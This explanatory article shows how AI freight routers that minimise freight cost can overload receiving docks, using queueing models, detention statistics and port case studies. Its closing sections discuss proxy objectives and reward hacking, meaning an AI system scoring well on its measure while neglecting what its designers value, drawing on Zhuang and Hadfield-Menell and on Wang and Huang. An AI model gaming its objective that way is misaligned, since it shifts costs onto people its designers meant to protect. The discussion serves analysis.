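# Side effects of locally optimised AI routing: how freight savings can overload the receiver

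## Freight routing software and the receiving dock

Freight routing software, called a router here, plans how goods travel from the companies that ship them to the companies that receive them. It decides which shipments share a truck, who carries them, what route they take, and when they arrive. It searches a very large number of possible plans for a cheap one, where cost usually means the freight bill, the amount the carriers charge.

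The receiving operation consists of the doors, yard, staff and equipment used to check in, unload and store arriving goods. Its costs fall under a different budget from freight, and often under a different company. If the routing software leaves these costs out of its calculation, a plan can look cheaper while it shifts queues, overtime and delays to the dock. Economists, operations researchers and AI safety researchers all study versions of this problem, in which an optimiser does well on its assigned measure but badly on something the measure omits.

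### From order to shelf

A grocery chain might order twelve pallets of canned soup from a food maker, for delivery to the distribution centre that supplies its shops. Twelve pallets fill about half a trailer. The food maker can send them today, or hold them until tomorrow and fill the rest of the trailer with another order for the same chain. The second option, called consolidation, costs less per pallet because carriers charge mostly for the truck and the miles.

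Next the food maker needs a carrier. It may have contracts with carriers at rates that hold for months, and it can also buy on the spot market, where prices change daily. The next step is planning the route, which includes choosing the roads, ordering any other stops and keeping within the driver's legal hours. A US driver may drive only within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty, and that clock generally keeps running during a wait at a dock. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the federal truck-safety agency, published plans in October 2026 for a pilot that would let some drivers pause the clock for up to three hours.

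The distribution centre offers appointment slots, and someone on the freight side books one. On the day, a clerk checks the truck in and the driver waits in the yard for a free door. A crew unloads the pallets onto the staging floor. Staff count and inspect them there, then a forklift driver puts them in the racks. The chain's own trucks later take the soup to the shops.

| Step | Who decides | Who usually pays |
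|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Food maker's router | Food maker |
| Carrier choice | Food maker's router, or a broker | Food maker |
| Route | Carrier's dispatcher or router | Carrier, out of the agreed price |
| Appointment | Receiver sets the slots; carrier, broker or food maker books | No separate bill; a bad slot costs the carrier time and the receiver labour |
| Check-in and yard wait | Receiver | Carrier and driver, in lost hours; the customer in part, through fees |
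| Unloading | Receiver | Receiver; sometimes the carrier, through a hired crew |
| Put-away | Receiver | Receiver |

The food maker makes the early choices and pays for them, while others pay the costs that arise after the delivery reaches the receiver's gate. Some chains buy their own inbound freight, so they pay both sets of costs. Even there, the transport and warehouse managers tend to have separate budgets, and a saving on freight shows up only in the transport budget.

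### The routing problem in symbols

Operations researchers call the underlying task the vehicle routing problem. It has many variants, and one convenient way to write it starts from a list of candidate trips. Each trip *r* specifies the shipments on board, the carrier, the order of the stops and the arrival time at each. It costs *cᵣ* in freight. The decision variable *yᵣ* equals 1 if the planner buys the trip and 0 if not. The router must then

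minimise Σᵣ *cᵣ yᵣ*

subject to two conditions:

- for every shipment *i*, the *yᵣ* of all trips that carry *i* add up to exactly 1, so that every shipment travels once;
- for every carrier *k*, the *yᵣ* of all trips that use *k* add up to no more than the trucks *k* has available.

A trip is a candidate only if its load fits the trailer, its arrivals fall within the delivery windows and its driver stays within legal hours. Thirty shipments have more than a billion subsets that might share a truck, even before choosing a carrier or time, so in practice software often returns a good plan without proving that it is the best.

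Door hours, unloading crews, yard space and staging floor usually appear nowhere in this. Delivery windows look as if they cover the dock, but a window only fixes when the site will accept one particular shipment, and ten trucks can all satisfy the same window. To bring the dock in, let *nₜ* be the number of trucks that the chosen trips bring to the site in hour *t*, and let *G* be the cost of receiving them: overtime, waiting, congestion on the floor. The fuller cost is

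Σᵣ *cᵣ yᵣ* + *G*(*n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*_T)

The freight part splits neatly into one price per trip. *G* doesn't. The soup truck may cost the dock almost nothing on a quiet morning and a great deal if it arrives behind five others, so nobody can attach its dock cost to the trip in advance. That is one practical reason why *G* goes missing. Another is that the data needed to estimate it often belong to a different company. (Some routing models do include dock limits.)

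An objective is the quantity an optimiser has to make as large or as small as possible, here the freight sum. The companies want soup on the shelf at a low total cost, so the freight sum is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that captures part of that goal. The system boundary separates what the optimiser models from what it leaves out, and here it is the gate of the distribution centre.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one plan costs $9,000 in freight and $1,000 in receiving, and a second costs $8,600 in freight and $1,900 in receiving. The router picks the second, which saves $400 in freight but adds $900 in receiving. The solver correctly minimised the costs it was given, which did not include receiving. This is local optimisation, which means improving the objective of one part of a system without counting the effects on the other parts. The extra $900 is an externality, a cost that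 falls on someone whose interests the decision-maker did not count. Economists mostly use that word for costs between separate parties, but two departments that ignore each other's budgets produce the same result.

### What AI adds in 2025 and 2026

One change is in how routing software calculates *cᵣ*. Older routers take prices from a rate table and driving times from a map, while a learned model estimates both from past trips and current conditions. Uber Freight, the trucking arm of Uber, quotes carriers a guaranteed price up front. Its chief executive, Lior Ron, said the pricing model uses hundreds of parameters, including weather, traffic and road closures (Villano, 2025, *How Uber Freight is leveraging AI to make truck routes more efficient*).

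Programmers used to write the rules a router follows to improve a draft plan, but with learned search, the software learns such rules by training on many routing problems. Chris Caplice of the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics described it this way at a webinar with Ron, adding that a continuously trained model can adapt when policies shift. Ron says the result is 10% to 15% fewer empty miles. That is the company's own figure, and it measures only transport, so it could improve just as much if the newly filled trucks all queued at the same dock.

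AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as phoning a carrier or booking a truck with little human help. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, uses them when a carrier fails to collect a less-than-truckload shipment, which shares a truck with other customers' goods. One agent contacts the carrier and another decides what to do next. The company told FreightWaves that the agents handle 95% of its missed-pickup checks and have cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. Its vice president Greg West also said that a return trip takes capacity from other shippers' freight, so the company knows about knock-on effects, at least within the carrier's network. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reports that the broker's agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes. They now quote ocean and air freight in two to three minutes, whereas an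 ocean quote could previously take three days.

In April, the supply-chain software company project44 (2026) launched a set of agents that handa freight purchase and its dock appointment to separate agents, the split that matters most for the dock. The Freight Procurement Agent compares contract rates with the market and automates carrier selection to reduce freight spending. The Slot Booking Agent manages appointment windows to make better use of the dock and speed up the receipt of goods. An orchestrator determines which agent runs first, what feeds into what, and when to escalate. The announcement describes a sequence of tasks, which does not by itself weigh a freight saving against a dock cost. If the procurement agent has already hired five trucks for Monday morning, the booking agent can only fit them into the slots available that day. The announcement does not make clear whether the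 orchestrator can send the purchase back for that reason.

Separate tools of this kind seem to be normal. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG of executives at 30 large logistics companies, 80% named a single standalone tool as their most impactful AI solution, and close to 90% put cost savings first when deciding where to deploy AI. BCG argues that automating one step and leaving the next manual only moves the bottleneck to the next step. The sample is small, BCG advises companies on this sort of integration, and its example is office work between quote and payment. The survey supports the claim that tools are fragmented, but it didn't measure effects at receiving docks.

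### What the detention surveys measure

Detention is the part of the receiving cost that people outside the warehouse do measure. It is the time a driver and truck are held at a site beyond the agreed free period, commonly two hours. The fullest recent account is *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024) by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), which has an interest in the answer because it is the trucking industry's own non-profit research body. The trade press still relies on this study two years later, as in Roberts's *Why Truck Detention Keeps Costing Fleets Time and Money* (2026).

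ATRI surveyed drivers and carriers about 2023 and added GPS records from nine customer sites. Drivers reported detention at 39.3% of stops, 6.5 percentage points less than in 2014. *Study shines a spotlight on costly, cascading effects of detention time* (Fisher, 2024) reports waits of under two hours at nearly 29.5% of all stops, two to four hours at about 5%, and more than four hours at about 5%.

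Most carriers don't record waiting time separately from loading and unloading time, so ATRI estimated the cost of detention by counting all time at a site beyond two hours. By this measure, drivers hauling full loads in ordinary enclosed trailers were detained at 33.5% of stops, for a total of 173 hours per driver per year. Carriers in that sector earned $99.54 an hour before fuel and charged a median detention fee of $50 an hour, but customers paid a fee for only 43.5% of incidents. An hour of detention therefore cost the carrier $49.54 if the customer paid and $99.54 otherwise, which came to about $13,455 per truck over the year. Across three sectors and some 873,000 trucks, ATRI estimated 135.9 million lost hours and up to $11.5 billion in lost revenue.

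That last figure assumes that carriers could have sold every freed hour at the usual rate, which is doubtful when freight is scarce. ATRI also reports $3.6 billion in expenses that fees did not cover. Roberts gives a total of more than $15 billion, apparently by adding the two figures. That sum counts part of the loss twice, because carriers would have paid most of the same wages, insurance and lease payments if the trucks had been on the road.

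Customers paid about $3,765 in fees per truck for hours in which it could have earned roughly $17,200, or 22 cents on the dollar. The carrier and driver absorb the rest. The delays also affect later stops. In 2023, 57.8% of truckload drivers were late for or had to cancel another stop at least once because the previous customer had kept them.

Work by the US Department of Transportation is older and more limited. *Driver Detention Times in Commercial Motor Vehicle Operations* (Dunn, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studied 31 carriers for FMCSA. It found that 11% of stops ran past two hours, by 1.4 hours on average, according to a summary by FMCSA's research chief in The Truckers Report. ATRI's figure was 33.5% under the same two-hour rule, which suggests that the result depends heavily on whose stops a study counts. The department's inspector general then used the 2013 data behind the FMCSA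 study for an audit in January 2018. The audit's main estimates, reported in Truck News' *Detention costs $1 billion, increases crash risk*, were that drivers and carriers lose more than $1 billion a year and that the expected crash rate is 6.2% higher for every extra 15 minutes of average time at a stop. FMCSA replied that it would be premature to draw any empirical conclusions about crashes or incomes from such limited data, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

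A larger federal study is under way, for which FMCSA planned to collect data from about 80 carriers and 2,500 drivers. Overdrive's *FMCSA reassesses 'detention' definition in latest study* describes a better definition of detention, which counts any time at a site that is not part of loading or unloading. The agency expected to publish by July 2025, but no final report appears to be public as of October 2026.

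### Why these figures cannot convict the router

None of these studies recorded how a load's arrival time was set. ATRI's published questionnaires cover trailer types, stops, hours, fees and contract or spot freight, but not routing software, consolidation or who picked the appointment. The data therefore can't be used to compare stops planned by routing software with stops planned by a person, or one site before and after it changed its software. For the same reason, the fall in detention since 2014 doesn't show that routing software isn't contributing to it.

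The best available hint is that carriers reported detention on 42.5% of spot-market stops and 33.8% of contract stops. A router that moves freight to the spot market when prices drop might therefore raise detention, but the gap may instead exist because spot freight goes to worse-run sites.

Detention also has other causes. Customers told ATRI about staff shortages and goods that were not ready. In the GPS records, detention at four food-processing plants rose from 10.1% of visits in May 2022 to 26.1% in October, which could be due to the harvest, staffing or many other factors. The surveys also include pick-ups, which don't involve a receiving dock. The two-hour rule further complicates studies of consolidation, because a full trailer takes longer to unload than a half-empty one. A router that fills trailers can therefore raise measured detention without causing any queueing.

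The figures can also understate the burden on the receiver. ATRI's total covers costs to carriers and drivers, but not the receiver's overtime or the cost of a blocked staging floor. Many sites let drivers drop a loaded trailer and leave, which ATRI lists among the ways to reduce detention. If a router sends such a site twenty trailers on a day when the crew can empty twelve, the drivers leave on time and recorded detention is close to zero, but eight loaded trailers stay in the yard overnight.

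## How a cheaper freight plan overloads a dock: a queueing model

The detention surveys do not establish whether routing software causes waits at docks. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much waiting would result if a router changed the pattern of arrivals. With only a few numbers about a dock, it can show that a cheaper freight plan can create a long queue without increasing the number of trucks per day.

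### From a freight saving to work at the dock

Saving on freight can burden a dock in three ways. Trucks can bunch up in the hours when transport is cheap, each truck can take longer to unload, and freight can concentrate at fewer sites.

Trucks bunch up when the same hours are cheap for everyone. This happened at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, though the cause was a fee rather than a router. In 2005 the terminal operators' non-profit company, PierPass, began charging for most containers that trucks moved on weekdays in the daytime, and nothing for nights and Saturdays. By 2018 this Traffic Mitigation Fee (TMF) was $72.09 per twenty-foot equivalent unit (TEU) of container capacity. According to PierPass' *TMF at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to Increase 4.2%* (2020) and the company's earlier announcements, trucks built up outside the terminals from about 3 p.m., waiting for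 the night shift to begin at 6 p.m. so they could avoid the fee. The Tioga Group's *An Analysis of Possible Alternative Models for the PierPass OffPeak Program* (2018), a consultants' study for PierPass, adds that some drivers finished their business in the late afternoon and then idled inside the terminals until after 6 p.m. The fee achieved its main purpose of moving trucks out of the weekday daytime, shifting about half of truck moves, but each driver who waited to avoid it made the line longer for the others.

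The terminals' own statistics left out much of the wait. Transport Topics' *Truckers, FMC Urge Changes to PierPass Fees* reports an official average for one quarter of 42 minutes in the terminal, timed from the gate. The Harbor Trucking Association, which also counted the queue outside, measured 83 minutes.

In November 2018 PierPass switched to a lower flat fee on all shifts and required appointments for import containers. All 12 terminals later reported that the late-afternoon queues had gone. This is the operators' own account, and they changed the fee and the booking system together, so nobody can say which change ended the queues.

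Trucks also bunch for reasons unrelated to a fee or a router. The National Academies' *Truck Drayage Productivity Guide* describes long queues forming before port gates open, because trucking firms usually pay drivers by the move and those who start early can earn more. *A Data-driven and multi-agent decision support system for time slot management* (2023), a study of the Port of Rotterdam, notes that truckers who avoid rush hour can create a peak at the terminal. It also describes the reverse, where a terminal's appointment system spreads out arrivals at the gate but pushes more trucks into rush-hour traffic. A planner who considers only the dock can therefore worsen road congestion, much as a freight router can overload the dock.

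A fuller truck occupies a dock door for longer. *Integrated trucks assignment and scheduling problem with mixed service mode docks* (2024) includes this in its scheduling model as a handling time for each unit of cargo. The longer stay doesn't necessarily increase the total time that doors are occupied, because one full trailer carries the same pallets as two half-empty ones and needs only one check-in. Suppose a crew spends 10 minutes opening and checking each trailer, then 2 minutes on each pallet. Two trailers of 12 pallets take 68 minutes, while one trailer of 24 takes 58.

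The gain disappears if the router fills the trailer with mixed products that staff have to sort on the floor. At 3 minutes a pallet, the full trailer takes 82 minutes. If the site gives a full trailer the same appointment length as a half-empty one, the next truck arrives before the door is free.

When a router can choose between sites, freight concentrates at the one that is cheaper to reach. Some transport decisions can still safely ignore the dock. Lange and Daduna (2022), in *The Weber Problem in Logistic and Services Networks under Congestion*, modelled trucks that carry goods from one production centre to several warehouses and queue at each for a limited number of unloading places. They found that the best location for the production centre depends only on the distances and each warehouse's share of demand, although unloading capacity affects how much the trucks can deliver and how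 many trucks the network needs. However, their model fixes the demand shares, whereas a router that picks the cheaper site changes them.

### Kingman's approximation

The British mathematician John Kingman published a formula in 1961 that estimates the average wait in a queue with one server, such as a dock with one door. In the form that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give it, with *u* for utilisation, it is

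*W* ≈ [*u* / (1 − *u*)] × [(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2] × *S*

where

- *W* is the average time a truck waits before unloading starts;
- *u* is utilisation, the share of the dock's capacity in use on average, which equals the trucks arriving per hour divided by the trucks the dock can unload per hour;
- *c*ₐ² is the irregularity of arrivals: the variance of the gaps between trucks, divided by the square of the average gap;
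- *c*ₛ² is the same measure for unloading times;
- *S* is the average time to unload a truck.

If trucks arrive at equal intervals, *c*ₐ² is 0. It is 1 if they arrive at random and independently of each other, and higher if they come in bursts.

The utilisation factor, *u*/(1 − *u*), rises from 4 at 80% utilisation to 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A dock that goes from 80% to 95% handles less than a fifth more work, but its average wait is almost five times as long. This is because a dock clears backlogs in its spare time, and at 95% it has only a quarter of the spare time it had at 80%.

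The table applies the formula to a dock that takes 24 minutes per truck, with *c*ₛ² at 0.5. Fairly regular arrivals have a *c*ₐ² of 0.5 and irregular ones 1.5. All these inputs are hypothetical.

| Utilisation | *u*/(1 − *u*) | Average wait, fairly regular arrivals | Average wait, irregular arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |
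| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes | 7 hours 36 minutes |

Irregular arrivals double the wait in every row even though the dock receives the same number of trucks. At 80% utilisation, they lengthen the wait almost as much as raising utilisation to 90% would with regular arrivals. Appointments reduce the irregularity but don't remove it, since trucks run late or don't come. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, even after the rate had improved, truckers still missed about 14% of their daytime appointments in 2019.

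Variation in unloading times has the same effect. Bartolucci and Vivo apply the mathematics to office work in which an AI tool drafts a document and a person checks it. In their example, the tool cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but a few drafts contain errors that take hours to fix, so *c*ₛ² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without the tool and 42 minutes with it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the tool shortens the wait because the lower workload matters more than the variation. A router that sends mostly quick single-product loads and an occasional badly mixed one could similarly reduce a dock's average unloading time but lengthen its queue.

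Because the utilisation factor rises faster as a dock gets busier, concentrating trucks at one dock also increases the average wait. Suppose two docks can each unload 25 trucks a day and each receive 20, so both run at 80%, with a factor of 4. A router then moves three trucks a day from one dock to the other because the second is cheaper to reach. The busier dock now runs at 92%, with a factor of 11.5, and the quieter one at 68%, with a factor of about 2.1. Averaged over all 40 trucks, the factor rises to about 7.5, so the average wait nearly doubles even though the two docks together still run at 80%.

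Real docks have several doors, and a truck can use whichever comes free. The wait is therefore shorter than at a single door with the same utilisation and time per truck, so the formula needs adjustment before it can predict waiting times at these docks in minutes. Waits still rise steeply near full capacity. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1 − ρ) scaling* (2017) proves upper limits for queues with many servers, and as utilisation (ρ) approaches 100%, these limits grow in the same way.

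### Twenty trucks in one day

Kingman's formula describes a queue that has run under the same conditions long enough to settle. It doesn't apply to a two-hour rush in which trucks arrive faster than the dock can unload them, because *u* is then above 1. Researchers often study such a rush with a steady-flow model, also called a fluid model, which treats trucks as a continuous stream and ignores random variation. *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (2020) notes that transport researchers rely heavily on these models because the usual long-run results don't hold when arrival rates change over time.

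In this example, a dock can unload 2.5 trucks an hour over a 10-hour day, or 25 in all. Twenty trucks are due at a steady 2 an hour, so the dock runs at 80% of capacity and the model gives no queue. The router then saves $100 on each of eight trucks by moving them from later in the day into the first two hours. Twelve trucks now arrive in those two hours, at 6 an hour, and the other eight arrive at 1 an hour over the rest of the day.

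| End of hour | Trucks arriving in the hour | Trucks waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 0 |

The queue grows by 3.5 trucks an hour, the difference between 6 arriving and 2.5 leaving, and reaches 7 after two hours. It then shrinks by 1.5 an hour and takes another 4.67 hours to clear, about 6.7 hours after opening. Plotted against time, the queue makes a triangle 6.67 hours wide and 7 trucks high. Its area is the total waiting time:

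½ × 6.67 hours × 7 trucks = 23.3 truck-hours

At an assumed cost of $50 per truck-hour, the waiting costs $1,167. The router has saved $800, so the companies and drivers together are $367 worse off. The plan would still lose money at any rate above about $34 per truck-hour. ATRI puts carriers' revenue at $99.54 an hour, and at that rate the same queue would cost over $2,300.

If the dock serves trucks in the order they arrive, a truck that arrives at the end of the second hour has seven ahead of it and waits 2.8 hours. Nearly five of the twenty trucks wait more than two hours before unloading starts, which is longer than the usual free period before detention charges begin.

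Trucks that the router didn't move also wait. If the eight moved trucks are spread evenly among the early arrivals, they account for 11.2 of the 23.3 truck-hours of waiting. The four trucks that were always due in the first two hours, and trucks that arrive later while the line is still clearing, account for the other 12.1. Even a router that counted the delay to every truck it moved would choose the new plan, because that delay costs $560 and the plan saves $800.

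A manager who checks capacity once a day would miss the overload. The dock can unload 25 trucks a day and 20 are coming, so average utilisation is 80% under both plans. The crew also finishes at the same time, with no overtime. But under the cheaper plan, trucks arrive at 240% of hourly capacity for two hours and at 40% for the other eight, which still averages 80%. Bartolucci and Vivo make the same point about their offices, where an AI tool looks cheaper than it is if the work it creates falls on customers or on another team whose time nobody measures.

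Random variation makes queues longer, and the steady-flow model leaves it out. *Modeling Tradeoffs between mobility, cost, and performance in Edge Computing* (2026) compares a similar approximation with simulated queues in a computer network where arrivals rise and fall in a wave. Delay stayed low until the peaks exceeded capacity, then grew sharply, and the approximation gave a lower bound on the wait. The estimate of 23.3 truck-hours of waiting under the bunched plan is therefore probably too low. But random variation would also cause some waiting under the original plan, where the model gives zero, so the extra waiting caused by the router could be more or less than 23.3 truck-hours. It may still have been right to move some of the eight trucks, but working out how many requires a separate calculation.

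### When the dock can absorb the peak

To prevent this queue entirely, the dock would need enough spare doors and crew to unload 6 trucks an hour for the first two hours, well over twice its normal rate, but a smaller increase is enough to change the result. Suppose the site has enough doors and forklifts to unload 4 trucks an hour early on, and the manager moves staff hours from the afternoon to the morning without adding any. The dock then unloads 4 an hour for two hours and 2.125 an hour afterwards, which is still 25 over the day. The queue peaks at 4 trucks, the waiting falls to 11.1 truck-hours, and the cost is about $556. This is less than the router's $800 saving, so the plan now saves money overall, provided that the manager learns of the rush early enough to change the shifts and the staff can change them.

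If drivers drop their trailers and leave, the same 23.3 hours become trailer-hours. An idle trailer costs much less than one with a truck and driver attached, so the plan may well save money. But the yard still needs room for seven loaded trailers, and the goods must be able to wait.

Longer opening hours also help, but they cost money. The International Transport Forum's *The Impact of Mega-Ships* (2015) reports that in a pilot near Hamburg, trips more than doubled when a coffee trader with its own trucks and warehouse moved containers from the port at night as well as by day. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, night and Saturday shifts cost the terminals a net $262 million in 2019, according to PierPass, and the fee covered about 85% of it. The appointment system there also had plenty of slack, with 30% of daytime slots and 41% of night slots unused in the third quarter of that year.

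Sometimes transport is cheap when the dock is quiet. A router that moves eight trucks from a morning rush to an empty afternoon then lowers both freight and dock costs. An objective that includes only freight costs doesn't distinguish this case from the harmful one, since both appear as $800.

### Larger ships and port peaks

Container shipping made a similar trade-off on a far larger scale, without routing AI. Shipping lines ordered bigger vessels because they cost less per container at sea, typically without consulting the ports that would unload them. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation linked to the OECD, reported in a 2015 study that the largest ships had doubled in capacity over the previous decade, while the vessel cost per container carried had fallen by roughly a third. But the newest generation of ships saved only a quarter to a sixth as much as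 the previous increase in size, and about 60% of that saving came from more efficient engines.

Bigger ships brought more containers to port at each call. The International Transport Forum cites research showing that the work of serving a container ship had grown by 709% since 1975, while the number of cranes working on each ship had grown by only 87%. A bigger ship also slows each crane, because containers have to travel further across the deck, much as a forklift driver has to travel further to unload a fuller trailer. In simulations of two ship sizes, each crane made about five fewer moves an hour on the larger ship. At a port with one very large ship a week, the time containers spent in the yard rose and fell with its visits. The Forum expected ports to need more flexible labour, and probably to pay more for it.

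The Forum compared 72 ships of 19,000 TEU with 98 ships of 14,000 TEU, which have almost the same total capacity, and estimated that the larger ships add about $0.4 billion a year to costs on land. Roughly a third of this was for cranes and other equipment, a third for dredging deeper channels, and a third for quays, yards and inland transport. Terminal operators usually buy the equipment, while public bodies often pay for the dredging and the roads. Truck, barge and rail companies bear most of the congestion. Some ports' fees even favoured the ships that caused these costs. Gdansk, for example, capped its port dues, so a ship of 19,000 TEU paid the same as one of 5,000 TEU.

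The Forum called the $0.4 billion estimate rough and tentative. It is probably too high, because it doesn't account for the capacity that ports already had. It also covers only added costs, so it doesn't show that larger ships had made shipping more expensive overall. The Forum did expect that a further increase to ships of 24,000 TEU would raise total transport costs, because little was left to save at sea.

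The evidence on trucks is mixed. At one port, trains carried more containers in and out when larger ships called, but road traffic didn't rise with ship size. The Forum also pointed out that if very large ships call often enough, the peaks merge into a steady high flow, which is easier to plan for.

The International Transport Forum's later discussion paper, *Container Ship Size and Port Relocation* (2018), again describes the savings at sea as substantial. The same year, The Tioga Group reported that large vessels had created surges of cargo at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and that the terminals needed more work and more truck trips to move the same volume than they had before the 2008 recession. Ship size was only part of the reason. Trucking companies also made extra trips because shipping lines had stopped supplying the wheeled frames on which trucks carry containers, and had formed alliances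 that made truckers return empty containers to different terminals.

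## What theory says about objectives that leave costs out

The router in the twenty-truck example and the shipping lines that ordered bigger vessels both did well on the costs they counted, but they left others out. Hitch (1953) described this kind of mistake in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, when the methods of operations research were spreading from the armed forces to business. An analyst needs a criterion, a test that separates better plans from worse ones, and Hitch complained that analysts usually took the first plausible one that came to mind. He warned that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

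### A department's test and the firm's aim

McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, developed Hitch's point with a case close to freight routing. The delivery department of a machinery maker wants the cheapest way to get parts to every customer within 48 hours, counting only its own costs. If it puts some deliveries on trucks, other departments may have to send their goods in part-filled railway wagons, which raises their transport costs. The department can also overlook benefits to the rest of the firm. The firm's own trucks could carry advertising, and they could lower production costs by giving the firm more choice of where to build plants. By ignoring these effects, the department can reject a plan that would help the firm as a whole, or accept one that would harm it.

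McKean defined sub-optimisation as a choice that an administrative level below the top makes from a fairly narrow list of options. He regarded it as unavoidable, but required the lower level to use the test that senior managers would use if they had to study the same problem. A grocery chain that buys its own inbound freight can meet this requirement by judging a routing plan on freight and receiving costs together.

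When the food maker and the chain are separate companies, no senior manager oversees both. The dock's cost is then an externality in the usual economic sense. McKean's example of an externality is a factory that burns soft coal and adds to its neighbours' laundry bills. According to a passage quoted in *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, Hitch thought economic theory was the only discipline that had tried to work out how lower-level and higher-level criteria fit together.

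### The incomplete-objective theorem

McKean gave no way to tell how large the loss from a bad criterion could get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, took up that question for an AI system whose objective includes only part of what its designer values. They assume that:

- the designer values *L* attributes of the world, and utility *U* rises with each of them;
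- the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those run out, more of one attribute means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the system maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes, fewer than *L*, and ignores the rest;
- the proxy never changes, and the system keeps improving its score towards the highest that the resources allow.

Their first result is that if the system settles in one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the system would not have settled.

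An attribute at its floor may do no harm if the floor is comfortable, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. Then, whatever utility level one names, full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below it. (A lower level needs a lower floor.)

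The proof takes all the feasible states worth at least some level *u* and picks the one with the highest proxy score, which exists by compactness. If an omitted attribute is still above its floor in that state, the system can trade a little of it for a little more of an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than every state worth *u* or more, so it must be worth less than *u*. A system that continues to the top score also ends in a state worth less than *u*.

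Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. True utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls. The same happened with every pair they tried, and each run ended below its starting utility.

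The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this is not obviously true. Extreme values are likely if the system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but less likely if it only has to keep them within a plausible range.

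A freight router minimises cost, so Russell's warning applies to it fairly directly. If an 8 a.m. arrival makes each trip $2 cheaper, the router moves every truck it can to 8 a.m., just as it would if the saving were $200. It stops only when it runs out of trucks or a delivery window rules out the move, because its objective assigns the same saving to the thirtieth truck at 8 a.m. as to the first.

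### Splitting 100 units between freight and slack

A small example shows how a proxy can start out helpful and become harmful. A firm has 100 units of resources. It spends *x* on freight efficiency and the remaining *y* on receiving slack, the spare capacity that lets a dock absorb a busy hour. The true value of a plan is

*V* = √*x* + √*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100

The square roots give both uses diminishing returns. The proxy is *x* alone.

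| Freight efficiency, *x* (the proxy) | Receiving slack, *y* | True value, *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The proxy improves at every step. True value also improves from 25 to 50, so a trial that ended there would look like a success to both the transport manager and the dock manager. From 50 to 75, true value falls back to exactly its level at 25, so a manager who compared only those two points would find no difference. From 75 to 100, it falls by 3.66, more than seven times the gain from 25 to 50.

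The direction changes because moving a unit to freight adds about 1/(2√*x*) and takes away about 1/(2√*y*). At *x* = 25, the move adds 0.100 and takes away 0.058. The two amounts are equal at *x* = 50, and at *x* = 75 the move adds 0.058 and takes away 0.100.

The example also illustrates the proof. Among all splits with a true value of at least 14, freight efficiency is highest at *x* = 64, where true value is 8 + 6 = 14. Moving one more unit to freight efficiency raises the proxy to 65 but lowers true value to 13.98.

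The loss stops when the value reaches 10, because slack cannot fall below zero. The theorem's more dramatic conclusion therefore requires a low floor. Ten is also the value at *x* = 0, so a firm that had spent nothing on freight efficiency would end no worse off than it began. In Kingman's approximation, by contrast, the average wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. A real dock would turn trucks away or stay open late before that, so its losses are limited too, but they could still be far greater than the firm would accept.

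### Giving the missing cost some weight

The proxy in this example gives slack no weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) considers AI agents that give an unmeasured quality some weight, but too little. Reward hacking means that an AI system scores well on its measure without doing what its designers wanted. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. The agent gives a measured quality the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is the quality's weight in the evaluation and *w* is its true weight. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)*w*.

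Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the best plan would, and that its result is worse than the best plan. It may still be better than where the firm started. With the 100 units above, and both *r* and *w* set to 1, the agent chooses these splits:

| Weight on slack | *x* | *y* | *V* | Loss against the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | none |
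| 0.75 | 64 | 36 | 14.00 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 29% |

Most of the loss comes from leaving slack out completely. The exact percentages depend on the square roots, but they suggest that even a poor estimate of the receiving cost could be much better than none.

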